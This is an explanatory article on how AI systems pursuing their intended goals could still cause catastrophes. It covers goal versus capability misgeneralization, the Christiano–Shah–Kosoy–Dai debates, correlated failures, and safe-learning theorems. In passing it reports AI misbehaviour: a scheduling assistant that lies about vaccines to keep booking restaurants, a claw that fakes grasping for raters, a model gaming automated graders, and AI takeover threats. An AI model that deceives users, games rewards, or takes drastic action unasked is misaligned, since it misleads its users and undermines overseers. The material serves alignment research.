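# Honest AI failures: how capable systems that pursue the intended goal could still cause a catastrophe

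## What an honest failure is, and how it differs from pursuing the wrong goal

An honest failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is harm that the system does while pursuing the goal its operators intended. A medical program fails honestly if it recommends a dangerous dose because it misjudges a rare kind of patient. If it recommends the same dose because its training taught it to raise sales of the drug, it is pursuing the wrong goal, although the harm to the patient may be the same. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses "benign" and "malign" for nearly the same contrast.

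Much of the writing on catastrophic risk from AI concerns wrong goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual worry that a highly capable system pursues an unintended goal and works out that disempowering humanity would help achieve it. Whether a capable system with the intended goal could also cause a catastrophe is a separate question, and the answer depends partly on what counts as a catastrophe. Here it means very large, irreversible harm. Some authors use a much stricter definition, reserving the term for human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A blackout that engineers repair within a week is not a catastrophe under either definition.

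### Training, and what lies outside it

Most current AI systems learn from examples. A face-recognition program, for instance, adjusts itself until it does well on a large set of practice cases, rather than following rules written by engineers. The training distribution is the range of situations those cases come from, together with how often each kind occurs. A situation is out-of-distribution when it differs from the training cases in a way that matters to the system's behaviour. New faces are usually not out-of-distribution for a face-recognition program, because they resemble the ones it practised on, but faces lit from below by a torch may be.

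The differences between training and deployment that cause trouble are often ones nobody thought to list. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training but could change afterwards, such as the absence of a major world war, the low price of clean water in rich countries, and the use of ordinary computers rather than quantum ones. A system's own actions can also take it outside its training distribution. In one of their experiments, an agent (a program that chooses actions) trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early on, which left it in a monster-free world it had rarely encountered in training. It kept collecting shields at the expense of the apples that earned points.

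### One game, two failures

The standard illustration comes from CoinRun, a platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it as a test for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn a numerical reward. The character starts at the far left of each level and must avoid fatal obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns any reward. The game can generate unlimited new levels, so an agent has to learn how to play rather than memorise a route.

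Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels until they reached the coin reliably, and then changed the game. In one test, they changed the contrast of the picture the agent receives. Their slides use this as the example of a capability failure, where the agent's skills do not carry over. In CoinRun, that means the character dies or gets stuck. In the other test, they put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

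After the second change, the agent kept its skill but no longer aimed for the coin. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that the reward contained no error, since the agent earned it if and only if it collected the coin. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go after it.

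*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives the two failures the names still in use. Capability misgeneralization, the source of honest failures, is acting incompetently out-of-distribution. Goal misgeneralization is competently advancing a goal other than the intended one.

Researchers in this field tend to regard incompetence as a milder problem than pursuing the wrong goal, and a three-dimensional game in Shah and colleagues' paper shows why. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When its view was flipped upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When its partner visited the spheres in a wrong order, it followed faithfully and collected so many penalties that it scored far below the 0 or 1 that an idle or random player would usually get. Langosco and colleagues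 conclude that a skilled agent with a wrong goal can steer towards arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas capability failures carry only the risk of "accidents due to incompetence". How severe those accidents could be depends on what the system controls.

### Telling purpose from floundering

In a video game an onlooker can see which failure has happened. Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition that did not rely on the onlooker, and borrowed one from earlier work that separates agents, which steer towards a goal, from devices, which merely react. Their test compares two probabilities:

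$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) > p_{\rm dev}(\tau)$$

Here τ (tau) is a trajectory, the full record of what the system did. The left-hand side is the probability of that record if the system is steering towards a goal, averaged over all the goals it might have. The right-hand side is the probability of the same record if the system has no goal and only follows a rule for responding to each observation, averaged over all such rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward in the new situation is low and the inequality holds on average. If the reward is low and the inequality fails, the system is floundering.

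The researchers tested this on paths through a small grid. The formula gave a path that led straight to where the goal used to be a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as a path that found the goal wherever it was. A path that wandered at random until it happened on a familiar route got about 0.07. The researchers had built each type of path by hand to resemble the behaviour it represented, so the test shows only that the formula sorts clear cases correctly. They also acknowledge that a sensible weighting over possible goals is hard to write down and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments, so the formula probably can't settle disputes about a chatbot.

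Shah and colleagues take a looser approach that applies to any learning system. They define a goal as a task that the system's behaviour can be viewed as performing well, whether or not the system represents or desires it. They also separate out failures of capability, which matters for honest failure. A failure is one of capability if a little extra tuning would not get the system to do the intended task well in the new situation, even if the system appears active.

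### Trying to do what the operator wants

For systems that take instructions from people, the corresponding idea is intent alignment. A system is intent-aligned when it is trying to do what its operator wants, whether or not it succeeds. The term describes the system's motive, not its knowledge or skill. A human assistant who books a noisy hotel for an employer who hates noise may be loyal but badly informed. The assistant can even be wrong about what the employer wants and still be loyal, as long as they are trying to satisfy the employer's wishes.

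Chatbots make mistakes of this sort. In February 2026, a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* (2026) reports a test in which 42 of 53 models recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The models seem to have been trying to help and missed something obvious.

One way to tell an honest failure from pursuit of the wrong goal is to look at how the system responds to correction. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user Alice always met friends in restaurants. An assistant with the intended goal would ask her whether she now prefers to meet online. The assistant in their example has instead learned the goal of booking restaurants, and when Alice asks for a video call, it talks her out of it with a false claim about vaccines. If another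 assistant booked a restaurant because it had never heard of the pandemic, then switched to video as soon as Alice objected, that would be an honest failure. It would do little harm because Alice was there to object.

### Where the classification is hard

Real cases are rarely this clear, and even CoinRun allows two readings. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent might not recognize the coin when it sits somewhere new. If so, the agent runs past the coin because of a perceptual fault, and its failure is closer to an honest one than to pursuit of the wrong goal. Under Shah and colleagues' condition, the answer would depend on whether slight retraining made the agent fetch the moved coin. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got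 that far. Choosing between two candidate goals in a toy game took a purpose-built experiment, and that experiment still does not rule out a perceptual fault.

The line is even harder to draw with language models. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each expression had two unknowns, and the computer asked the user for their values before answering. Given 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues describe this as competent pursuit of an unintended goal, asking at least one question before answering. Most people would call it a stupid mistake. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, but the paper's definition counts it as a goal failure because the model could plainly do the sum.

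The same difficulty arises with systems far more capable than Gopher. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), the commentator thezvi writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. He attributes this to a lack of wisdom, which would make the failure honest. He also notes that the model is very good at producing whatever an automated grader will rate highly, and concludes that it "seems pretty misaligned to me". This is one reviewer's impression, but he offers both diagnoses, and the behaviour he describes could fit either.

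Reward hacking, which means scoring well in an unintended way through a flaw in how the score is set up, does not count as an honest failure. Ngo and colleagues cite a simulated claw that people trained to grasp a ball by rating its attempts. The policy learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping and won the raters' approval. Reward hacking also differs from goal misgeneralization. As Langosco and colleagues note, a reward hacker gets a high score from the reward its designers wrote, while the agent that runs past the coin gets a low one. The two faults can also occur together, and it is not always possible to tell which is present. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues leave open whether it had learned to be informative even when that was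 harmful, or whether its human raters, who were instructed to put helpfulness first, had rewarded such answers.

Distinguishing honest failure from pursuit of the wrong goal matters because the two need different remedies. Ngo and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of each action and one that scores those results. Better predictions would fix much incompetence, but if the scoring is skewed, they make the system more effective at reaching the wrong result. Research on the goal problem has therefore developed separately. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves, within a formal model, that goal misgeneralization can arise when training approximately maximises the average score, but cannot arise when training minimises the worst expected shortfall from the best achievable score. Existing methods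 do not always achieve that minimum.

### Jagged competence

A system capable enough to be dangerous could still make basic mistakes, because present systems improve unevenly. Their competence is jagged, meaning that they can be superhuman at some tasks and fail at elementary ones, in a pattern that does not match what humans find easy or hard.

O'Toole (2026) traces the phrase "jagged intelligence" in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In September 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier", where AI can do some tasks but not others that seem no harder. In July 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, used "jagged intelligence" in a post about models that could solve complex math problems but could not say whether 9.11 or 9.9 was larger. Mollick replied with a link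 to the earlier paper, and Karpathy said he might have come across it. The Indian Express' *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* quotes Karpathy as saying that year that some things work and some fail catastrophically "and it's not always obvious which is which".

Frontier models still show this pattern. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, the same model ranked first outright in 11 of 21 abilities, yet no model scored above 45.3% at recognising text content in images.

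A good average can hide such gaps completely. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) trained small networks to forecast the next item in a sequence, where the right forecast depends on a hidden switch that earlier items flip on or off. On ordinary sequences, the average error was more than thirty times smaller than his threshold for passing. On sequences built to test the switch, the worst error was about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the full distance between the correct forecasts for "on" and "off". In the worst case, a network that was nearly perfect on ordinary sequences gave roughly the forecast for the opposite switch position. Tsiokos leaves open whether large systems behave the same way.

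### From a mistake to a catastrophe

An honest mistake by a capable system is ordinarily a nuisance. For it to become a catastrophe, four things have to happen together:

1. **The system fails off-distribution.** It meets a situation unlike its training, or one that falls into a gap in its skill, and acts incompetently.
2. **It gives no warning.** Neither its output nor its past record marks this case as different. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the errors of generative AI as often "local" and "opaque": a small change of phrasing or formatting can turn a good answer into a bad one, and users struggle to predict when.
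3. **People trust it anyway.** They act on its output, or let it act, without a check that would have caught the error.
4. **It acts where nobody can undo the harm.** There is no second attempt.

Removing any one of these conditions would keep the damage short of a catastrophe. For example, the program could halt when a task is beyond its abilities, or a supervisor could check its work. But the conditions are not independent, because a long run of excellent results both makes it harder to see what the program can't do and leads people to trust it.

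Shah and colleagues devised a forestry game that illustrates the last condition on a small scale. An agent that learns as it plays earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent became good at chopping before it learned to hold back, and it usually cut down every tree. Shah and colleagues classify this as a misgeneralized goal, though one could as fairly say the agent didn't yet know how the trees regrow. As long as the game guaranteed a little regrowth, the trees returned after a long barren period and the agent eventually learned to cut sustainably. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth to zero, the agent still drove the trees extinct, and nothing it might have learned afterwards could bring them back.

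## Arguments over whether honest mistakes can be catastrophic

In February 2018, Paul Christiano argued for treating honest failures as the lesser danger. He admitted two weak points in his argument, and later objections are mostly about those.

### Why Christiano worried less about benign failures

Christiano started by observing that good average performance is not very reassuring when a system is powerful. If the system can quickly do irreversible damage, its developers need assurance that it will never fail too badly, even in new situations or on rare occasions. The question is then which failures this assurance has to cover.

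Christiano described a benign failure as one in which a system meets something new, does not know how to handle it and performs poorly. It may behave erratically or in ways that help an attacker. He compared such failures to physical or cybersecurity vulnerabilities, such as a weak lock, which give hostile people an opening but do not systematically work against human values. In a malign failure, the system stays competent and steers towards a goal nobody intended, so its errors all push the same way. Christiano therefore regarded malign failures as an existential risk in their own right, and benign ones as an existential risk only in combination with some other danger. He concluded that developers should aim to prevent malign failures even in the worst case, and that preventing every benign failure is probably neither necessary nor possible.

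Christiano's doubt about eliminating benign failures comes from how developers search for them. They can train an adversary, a second program that looks for inputs that make the first one fail, and then retrain the first on those inputs. As an illustration, he supposed that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching would then find about two dozen failures, and a second year would add one more. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will produce kinds of failure that the adversary never found.

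Christiano was more hopeful about malign failures because they require intelligence, which a system gets from training. The usual training method, gradient descent, adjusts a system step by step to reduce its errors on the training cases, so a part that never does anything on those cases cannot become intelligent. Any part capable of a malign failure must therefore be active during training, where researchers might be able to find it by examining the system's inner workings. One commenter thought this assumed that systems never generalise beyond their training. Christiano replied that he was claiming only that the intelligent parts must do something on the training cases. He thought the prospects of catching benign failures this way were much worse. That makes sense, since a benign failure may come from a missing skill, which leaves no active part to find.

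The comparison with vulnerabilities supports a claim about the direction of errors much more than one about the size of any single error. Mistakes that favour no particular outcome tend to cancel out over many decisions, and people can repair them as they occur. But if one error destroys something irreplaceable, no later error can cancel it.

### Two limits on the argument

Christiano wrote that benign failures may pose an existential risk in high-stakes situations, just as human incompetence may. This is a large concession, because people decide whether to use AI systems in such situations. The same benign failure, misreading an unusual signal, does little harm in a program that sorts photographs but could do a great deal in one that advises a nuclear command.

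Christiano also conceded that incompetence can systematically work against human values when a system searches for the best plan. Suppose a system predicts what a person would prefer, then looks through every available strategy for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, he argued, the search will apply the system's intelligence to something the person does not want.

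How badly this goes depends on what "slightly wrong" means. Let U(x) be the true value of plan x to the person, Û(x) the system's estimate of it, and x* the plan with the highest estimate. If the estimate is never off by more than some small amount δ, then

$$U(x^*) \ge \max_x U(x) - 2\delta$$

so the chosen plan falls short of the best one by at most 2δ, however hard the system searches. The danger comes from estimates that are accurate for nearly every plan and badly wrong for a few. Suppose the system rates one plan in 10,000 as wonderful when it is in fact disastrous. If it compares ten plans, it will come across a disastrous one about once in a thousand runs. If it compares a million, it will come across about a hundred, and because their estimates are the highest, it will almost certainly pick one of them. A more thorough search makes the outcome worse.

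Such a system has an honest motive but does the kind of harm Christiano associated with malign failure. He suggested building corrigible systems, which keep people informed and able to correct them, instead of systems that look for the optimal plan. He hoped this would sharpen the line between benign and malign failures, but called the hope "highly speculative".

### Splitting motivation from competence

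The idea of intent alignment, trying to do what the operator wants, comes from a definition Christiano proposed in April 2018. He listed serious mistakes that an aligned system could still make, such as missing a harmful side effect or building an unaligned successor while trying to build an aligned one.

Rohin Shah, later the first author of the paper on goal misgeneralization, defended the definition in the discussion that followed. Researchers had often divided the problem of safe AI into defining the right behaviour and then optimising for it. Shah preferred to divide it into motivation (getting a system to try to help) and competence (making it good at helping). He noted that people already manage the motivation part. It is easy to imagine a human assistant who sincerely wants to help, but hard to imagine one who could write down the ideal behaviour for someone else's goals and then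 carry it out.

Shah's main safety argument was about how each approach fails. When a system optimises hard for a definition, a small flaw in the definition can lead to very bad outcomes, as in the plan search above. He thought a well-motivated system that makes mistakes would probably cause small problems and seemed much less likely to cause human extinction. He allowed one clear exception, since such a system might build an unaligned successor. He also conceded that the split was informal and that little research had yet used it.

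Researchers still use this division, but they disagree about which half matters more. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes harms caused by misdirected competence from harms caused by incompetence, and argues that researchers who worry about different harms will want different things from alignment. An AI takeover would require a competent system. Researchers who worry about misinformation often have incompetence in mind, and may therefore give priority to reducing "hallucination", a language model's tendency to invent facts. On this view, a laboratory could make good progress against takeover while leaving much of the risk of honest failure in place.

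### Well-meant plans that are sophisticated and disastrous

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, challenged the idea that well-meant mistakes will be small. She argued that a system trying to help could still mistakenly pursue a sophisticated plan that would be catastrophic for the user, because it could be incompetent in one part of its reasoning and competent in the rest.

One of her examples is inverse reinforcement learning, a method in which a system infers what people want by watching what they do. If the method's assumptions about human behaviour are poor, the system may infer entirely the wrong goal and then pursue it skilfully. Kosoy asked whether such a system is trying to do what the user wants but is mistaken, or is pursuing something unrelated. Shah answered that, as she described it, the system was not intent-aligned, and even more clearly not corrigible.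 He agreed that the boundary was fuzzy.

Kosoy's stranger example involves an assistant that comes to believe it is living in a simulation run by a hostile intelligence. It expects the simulated user to approve some irreversible action, so it acts and does the damage in the real world. Shah replied that a system that could predict the real user's refusal would not count as corrigible. Kosoy answered that the false belief stops the system from predicting the refusal. Shah accepted that such failures were possible in theory but thought them surprising in practice, particularly in a system trained to be corrigible. The first very capable systems might never consider the simulation hypothesis.

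Kosoy argued that even an unlikely risk can be urgent if it is severe and would take a long time to solve. Shah responded with an analogy in which someone must say whether 21 coin flips will produce more heads than tails, and can try to build one of two machines to report the flips. The first is easy to build but misreports each flip 1% of the time. The second is perfect but has only a 50% chance of being finished in time. By my calculation, the first machine gives the right answer about 97% of the time and the second about 75%, assuming a random guess if it isn't ready.

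Shah argued that an imperfect solution to the larger part of a problem can be worth more than an attempt to solve all of it that is unlikely to succeed. This is a reason to work on motivation first, but the risk of honest failure would remain.

Shah and Kosoy also disagreed about whether theory could protect against errors nobody had foreseen. Shah imagined engineers who have never seen a bridge collapse from resonance, in which rhythmic pushes make the swaying build up. They might prove their bridge safe using a model that leaves resonance out. Kosoy replied that resonance follows from the basic equations of anything that oscillates, so a proof that the bridge stays stable under all forces within realistic limits would cover it even if the engineers had never heard of it. Shah doubted that anyone could state realistic limits for something as complex as the real world. On either view, safety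 depends on the assumptions, and a well-meaning system can get those wrong.

### Mistakes of judgement

Wei Dai, another participant, found the split useful but did not accept that it separated urgent problems from less urgent ones. Some of the problems he considered most serious fell on the competence side. A system sincerely trying to help might give people power faster than their moral thinking could adapt, or offer them new technologies as hard to resist as an addictive game. If a user asked for a moral argument, it might produce one that was wrong but extremely persuasive. People might then change what they value for bad reasons and no longer want to change back.

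Shah thought that a well-motivated system would easily recognise that it should help people understand their values, and should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai asked how it would know which actions were high-impact. That depends on what one values, so a system that is very unsure about human values might find that almost any action could qualify. But another participant reported unpublished experiments in which penalising a system for changing its ability to achieve even random or simple goals still produced the desired caution. If that result holds in realistic settings, a system could be careful without first knowing what people value.

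The commenter zhukeepa raised a related difficulty about asking permission. A corrigible system checks with its operator before doing anything drastic, but it learns from examples which actions are drastic, and may not recognise a kind that the examples did not include. It could then take a drastic action without asking, by honest mistake. Zhukeepa contrasted a system that helps a programmer build a website with a new chief executive who takes over from a company's founder. The programmer can undo the system's mistakes by restoring an earlier version of the code. If the executive misunderstands what made the company work, the founder may be unable to undo the damage.

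Christiano disputed several steps of this argument, including the claim that corrigibility depends critically on recognising high-impact actions. He said that a system that overlooks the moral importance of a decision may destroy a great deal of value, but that this does not make it incorrigible. Dai objected that a system worse than a typical human at modelling its user would have to either refuse many requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano answered that modelling the user is only one of many things that affect an assistant's safety, and that others could outweigh this weakness.

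Like Dai, he accepted that an intent-aligned AI could still make catastrophic mistakes. He pointed out that perfect safety would require a perfect understanding of physics and of every relevant moral fact. His example was an AI that inadvertently causes a catastrophe in high-energy physics. He thought that learning enough physics to prevent it would be valuable, but he did not want to call that work alignment. His dispute with Dai was therefore largely about which problems deserve attention first.

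### Does an incompetent system limit its own damage?

Shah's expectation of small problems fits the common intuition that a system prone to elementary mistakes couldn't do enormous harm. Doing such harm would take a long series of difficult steps, often while people tried to stop it, and the system would fail somewhere along the way.

This argument is persuasive about a system trying to seize power, which has to overcome opposition. An honest failure often meets no opposition, because people chose to deploy the system and gave it what it needs. It can also set off dangers that already exist. An operator who opens the wrong valve at a chemical plant can cause a disaster without knowing how to make the chemicals.

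Present systems have uneven competence, so a system can have the skill to cause large effects without the judgement to avoid mistakes. The intuition that a system too weak to avoid a mistake would be too weak to make a large one also depends on treating competence as a single quantity.

An AI system could be superb at engineering microbes but poor at predicting ecosystems. If its operators asked for a microbe that digests plastic waste, it might design one that works extremely well and spreads quickly, without foreseeing that the microbe would also consume plastic people need. The design would be sound in every respect that laboratory tests could check. The mistake would be hard to reverse because the microbe works so well, whereas a less skilled system would have produced one that died in the lab.

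A defender of the self-limiting view could reply that poor ecological judgement would have shown up in earlier, smaller projects, so operators would know not to trust the system with this one. That will often be true, but small projects may not test the same judgement as large ones, and some effects appear only at scale. So incompetence limits damage when a system must win against opposition, or when its weaknesses show up before the stakes rise, but not in general.

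### Many sites, one flaw

An honest mistake can also become large by happening in many places at once. Suppose 1,000 sites, such as hospitals or power stations, each use an AI system with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is one a year, whether or not the sites' failures are connected. The table compares sites that fail independently, sites that all fail together because of one shared flaw, and sites where a tenth of each site's risk comes from a shared flaw.

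| In one year | Independent | One shared flaw | One-tenth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | 37% | 99.9% | 41% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

The average harm is the same in all three cases if harm adds up from site to site, but often it does not. A country might cope with nine failed hospitals by moving patients to others, but have nowhere to send them if a thousand fail. If ten failures are enough to overwhelm it, disaster is roughly 9,000 times more likely when the sites share the flaw than when they are independent, and about 900 times more likely when only a tenth of the risk is shared.

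A shared flaw also gives less warning. If the sites fail independently, at least one will probably fail within a few years, and the other operators can learn from it. With one shared flaw, there is a 95% chance that all 1,000 sites will run for 50 years without a failure. Operators could reasonably take that record as proof of safety, even though the shared flaw would probably produce the same record.

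Backup systems have the same problem. If three independent checkers each miss a given error one time in 1,000, all three miss it one time in a billion, but if they are copies of the same model with the same blind spot, the second and third don't help catch errors in that blind spot.

These figures depend on copies of a model failing together, which real systems may not do. Copies share the same weaknesses, but they must all meet a situation that exposes one. A thousand hospitals see different patients on any given day, so a common-cause failure also needs a common trigger, such as a pandemic, a faulty software update or an attacker who tries the same input everywhere. Christiano had an attacker in mind when he compared benign failures to vulnerabilities. A weakness that would rarely matter by chance becomes dangerous when somebody looks for it and can use it against every copy.

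Using models from different developers should help to the extent that their errors differ. The car-wash question is a small example of models sharing an error. In the test that R&D World reported, 42 of 53 models made the same mistake. Someone who got the wrong answer from one of them and then asked another at random would have had about a 79% chance of getting the same wrong answer. The question became popular because models got it wrong, so it isn't evidence of how often they share errors in general. But it shows that asking a second model can be of little help when the first is wrong.

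### Estimates that reasoning cannot settle

Christiano and Dai agreed on much of how a well-meaning AI might corrupt human values, but differed widely on how much it mattered. Christiano put the chance of solidly superhuman AI within 20 "subjective" years, a measure that allows for AI speeding up the pace of change, at more than one in three. In that case, he guessed, alignment failures would destroy perhaps 20% of the future's value, which gives an expected loss of about 0.3% a year over that period. He thought that work on the corruption of values might be ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. Dai considered value corruption and alignment failure comparable risks, and put each above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within the same period. He said he was not sure how to argue the point with Christiano.

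The four conditions for an honest catastrophe leave a similar gap. The system must fail in a new situation, give no warning, have people's trust and act where nobody can undo the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition holds in one deployment in ten. All four then hold together in one deployment in 10,000 if they are independent, or one in ten if they always occur in the same deployments. Reasoning can identify the conditions and explain why a long record of success would tend to bring them together, but only evidence about real systems and their users can narrow that thousandfold range.

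## Mathematical results on learning when a mistake cannot be undone

An honest mistake becomes a catastrophe only when nobody can undo the harm, and most mathematical work on machine learning leaves out such situations. Researchers can prove that certain programs will learn to do well in an environment they initially know nothing about. But Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of these proofs assume no single mistake does too much harm.

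The proofs need this assumption because the programs learn by trial and error. A program that decides which of ten advertisements to show on a website can show each one a few hundred times and then settle on the most popular. Averaged over years of use, the loss from showing the less popular ones early on is almost nothing per day. Someone who used the same method to find the tastiest of ten wild mushrooms might eat a poisonous one and die in the first round.

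Theorists measure a program's losses during learning as regret, the gap between its score and that of a good reference strategy. The usual aim is for the average regret per step to shrink to zero as the run gets longer. Some proofs make errors recoverable by returning the program to its starting point at intervals, or by assuming it can always get from any state to any other. Others compare the program only with the best it could do from its current state. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that, under this comparison, a program can ruin everything and still count as successful, because nothing it does afterwards makes any difference.

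A problem called "Heaven or Hell" illustrates the difficulty. A program must choose between two actions. One earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other earns 0 forever. The program can't tell them apart without trying one, and by then the choice is permanent. No algorithm can guarantee a good result here, so any useful theorem has to assume that the program has some other source of information.

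### How small risks add up

Suppose a system has a 0.999 chance of avoiding disaster at each step, given that it has avoided disaster so far. Its chance of getting through 1,000 steps is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

The chance of lasting 5,000 steps is below 1%. To have a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 steps, the system would need a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per step. To have the same chance of lasting a million steps, it would need a risk of about 1 in 100 million per step.

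When harm is permanent, the total risk over the whole run has to shrink towards zero, and a falling error rate does not ensure that. A typical learning guarantee allows the number of mistakes to grow with the square root of the number of steps. A program that meets it might make 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million, so its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. But if each mistake carries a 1% risk of disaster, its chance of avoiding disaster drops from 37% after 10,000 steps to about 1 in 23,000 after a million.

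### Learning from a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell let the program ask for help. At each step it sees a situation and either chooses an action or asks a mentor to show it what they would do. The mentor might be a doctor supervising a medical system or a human driver in a robotic car. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step. The researchers use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including a car crash or a serious medical error, so their results also cover events much smaller than those usually discussed in this subject.

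The program's score is the product of its payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. Its regret over T steps is the mentor's chance minus its own:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here x is the situation, y the program's action, πᵐ(x) the mentor's action and μ the payoff. The program learns only from the mentor's answers and never sees the payoffs. This is realistic because people can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. As T grows, a good program's regret must go to zero, and so must the share of steps on which it asks the mentor. Without the second requirement, it could meet the first by asking every time.

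The program also has to apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization. If the mentor would take some action in situation x′, then taking it in a similar situation x is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do in x. The extra risk is at most L times the distance between x and x′, where L is a fixed number.

### Why asking now and then can fail

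Plaut and colleagues prove that the problem is impossible in general, even with a mentor and local generalization. For any program that queries the mentor on a vanishing share of steps, there are environments in which the mentor is perfectly safe and the program is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the program is given L and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

The proof builds such an environment. Each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the environment divides that range into many equal strips. In every strip, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, with the risk greatest in the middle of the strip and zero at its edges. The safe action varies from strip to strip with no pattern, so the program learns nothing about one strip from the mentor's answer in another and can only guess in strips where it has never asked.

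For example, with a million steps, 1,000 questions, 10,000 strips and L equal to 1, the questions reach at most a tenth of the strips, so the program guesses on about 900,000 steps and gets about 450,000 wrong. Each wrong choice carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the program about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, whereas the mentor would have been certain to avoid it.

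The proof uses an intermediate number of strips. With a million strips, local generalization would make the risk of each wrong choice so low that the program would survive at least 61% of the time even if it were always wrong. With only a few, the program could ask about all of them. A suitable number in between always exists when the share of questions approaches zero.

This is a worst case, and few real environments are as bad. But it rules out a guarantee that a system can learn any dangerous job from occasional supervision.

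### When asking is enough

The program fails in the strip environment because the mentor's behaviour has no overall pattern. Plaut and colleagues therefore add the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a rule matching every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of rules that give a drug to anyone whose temperature is above some cutoff has VC dimension 1. For any single patient, some rules in the class give the drug and others don't, but no rule gives it to the cooler of two patients and not to the hotter one. In the strip environment, the VC dimension grows without limit as the run gets longer.

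The positive theorem holds under either of two conditions. The first is that the class has finite VC dimension and the situations aren't too concentrated in any one region. The second is that the class has finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement but lets the situations arrive in any order. In both cases, there is an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking for help go to zero as the run gets longer.

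The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. On randomly chosen steps it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of policies that would have answered differently. On all remaining steps it picks a policy according to the weights. It takes the action that policy proposes if its record of earlier questions includes a similar enough situation in which the mentor took the same action. Otherwise it asks the mentor.

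The weights limit how often the program is wrong, and the familiarity check limits how much risk each mistake can add. Suppose a single number describes each situation, L is 1, and we ignore constant and logarithmic factors. In a run of a million steps, the theorem then limits the program to about 100 mistakes, each adding about a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, for a total risk of about 1%. In a run of a billion steps, the limit is about 1,000 mistakes, but each adds a risk of only about 1 in a million, so the total is about 0.1%. The program achieves this by using a stricter standard of familiarity in longer runs. It has to ask more questions in total, but on a smaller share of steps, about 10% in the first run and 3% in the second.

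### Environments that remember

In the 2024 setting, the program and its mentor face the same sequence of situations, and the only goal is to avoid catastrophe. In real work, a system's actions change what it faces next, and operators want it to be useful as well as safe. The 2025 paper covers this case. It allows an unlimited number of possible states, including some the program can never leave, and the program is never reset to the start.

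Regret here is the total reward the mentor would have collected on its own path minus the total the program collects on its path. In the Heaven or Hell problem, the regret of a program that chose Hell would grow with every step it spent there. Plaut and colleagues split this regret into two parts: how much worse the program's states are than the mentor's, and how much worse its actions are than the mentor's would be in the states the program reaches. They show that an algorithm with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe keeps both parts small. The same method of asking the mentor in unfamiliar situations therefore earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor, while the share of steps on which it asks goes to zero.

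Vanessa Kosoy, who had argued that well-meant plans can be disastrous, was among the researchers who had earlier proved related results for environments with a finite number of states. A program in such an environment can eventually ask about every state, but this does not work for a system that never meets exactly the same situation twice.

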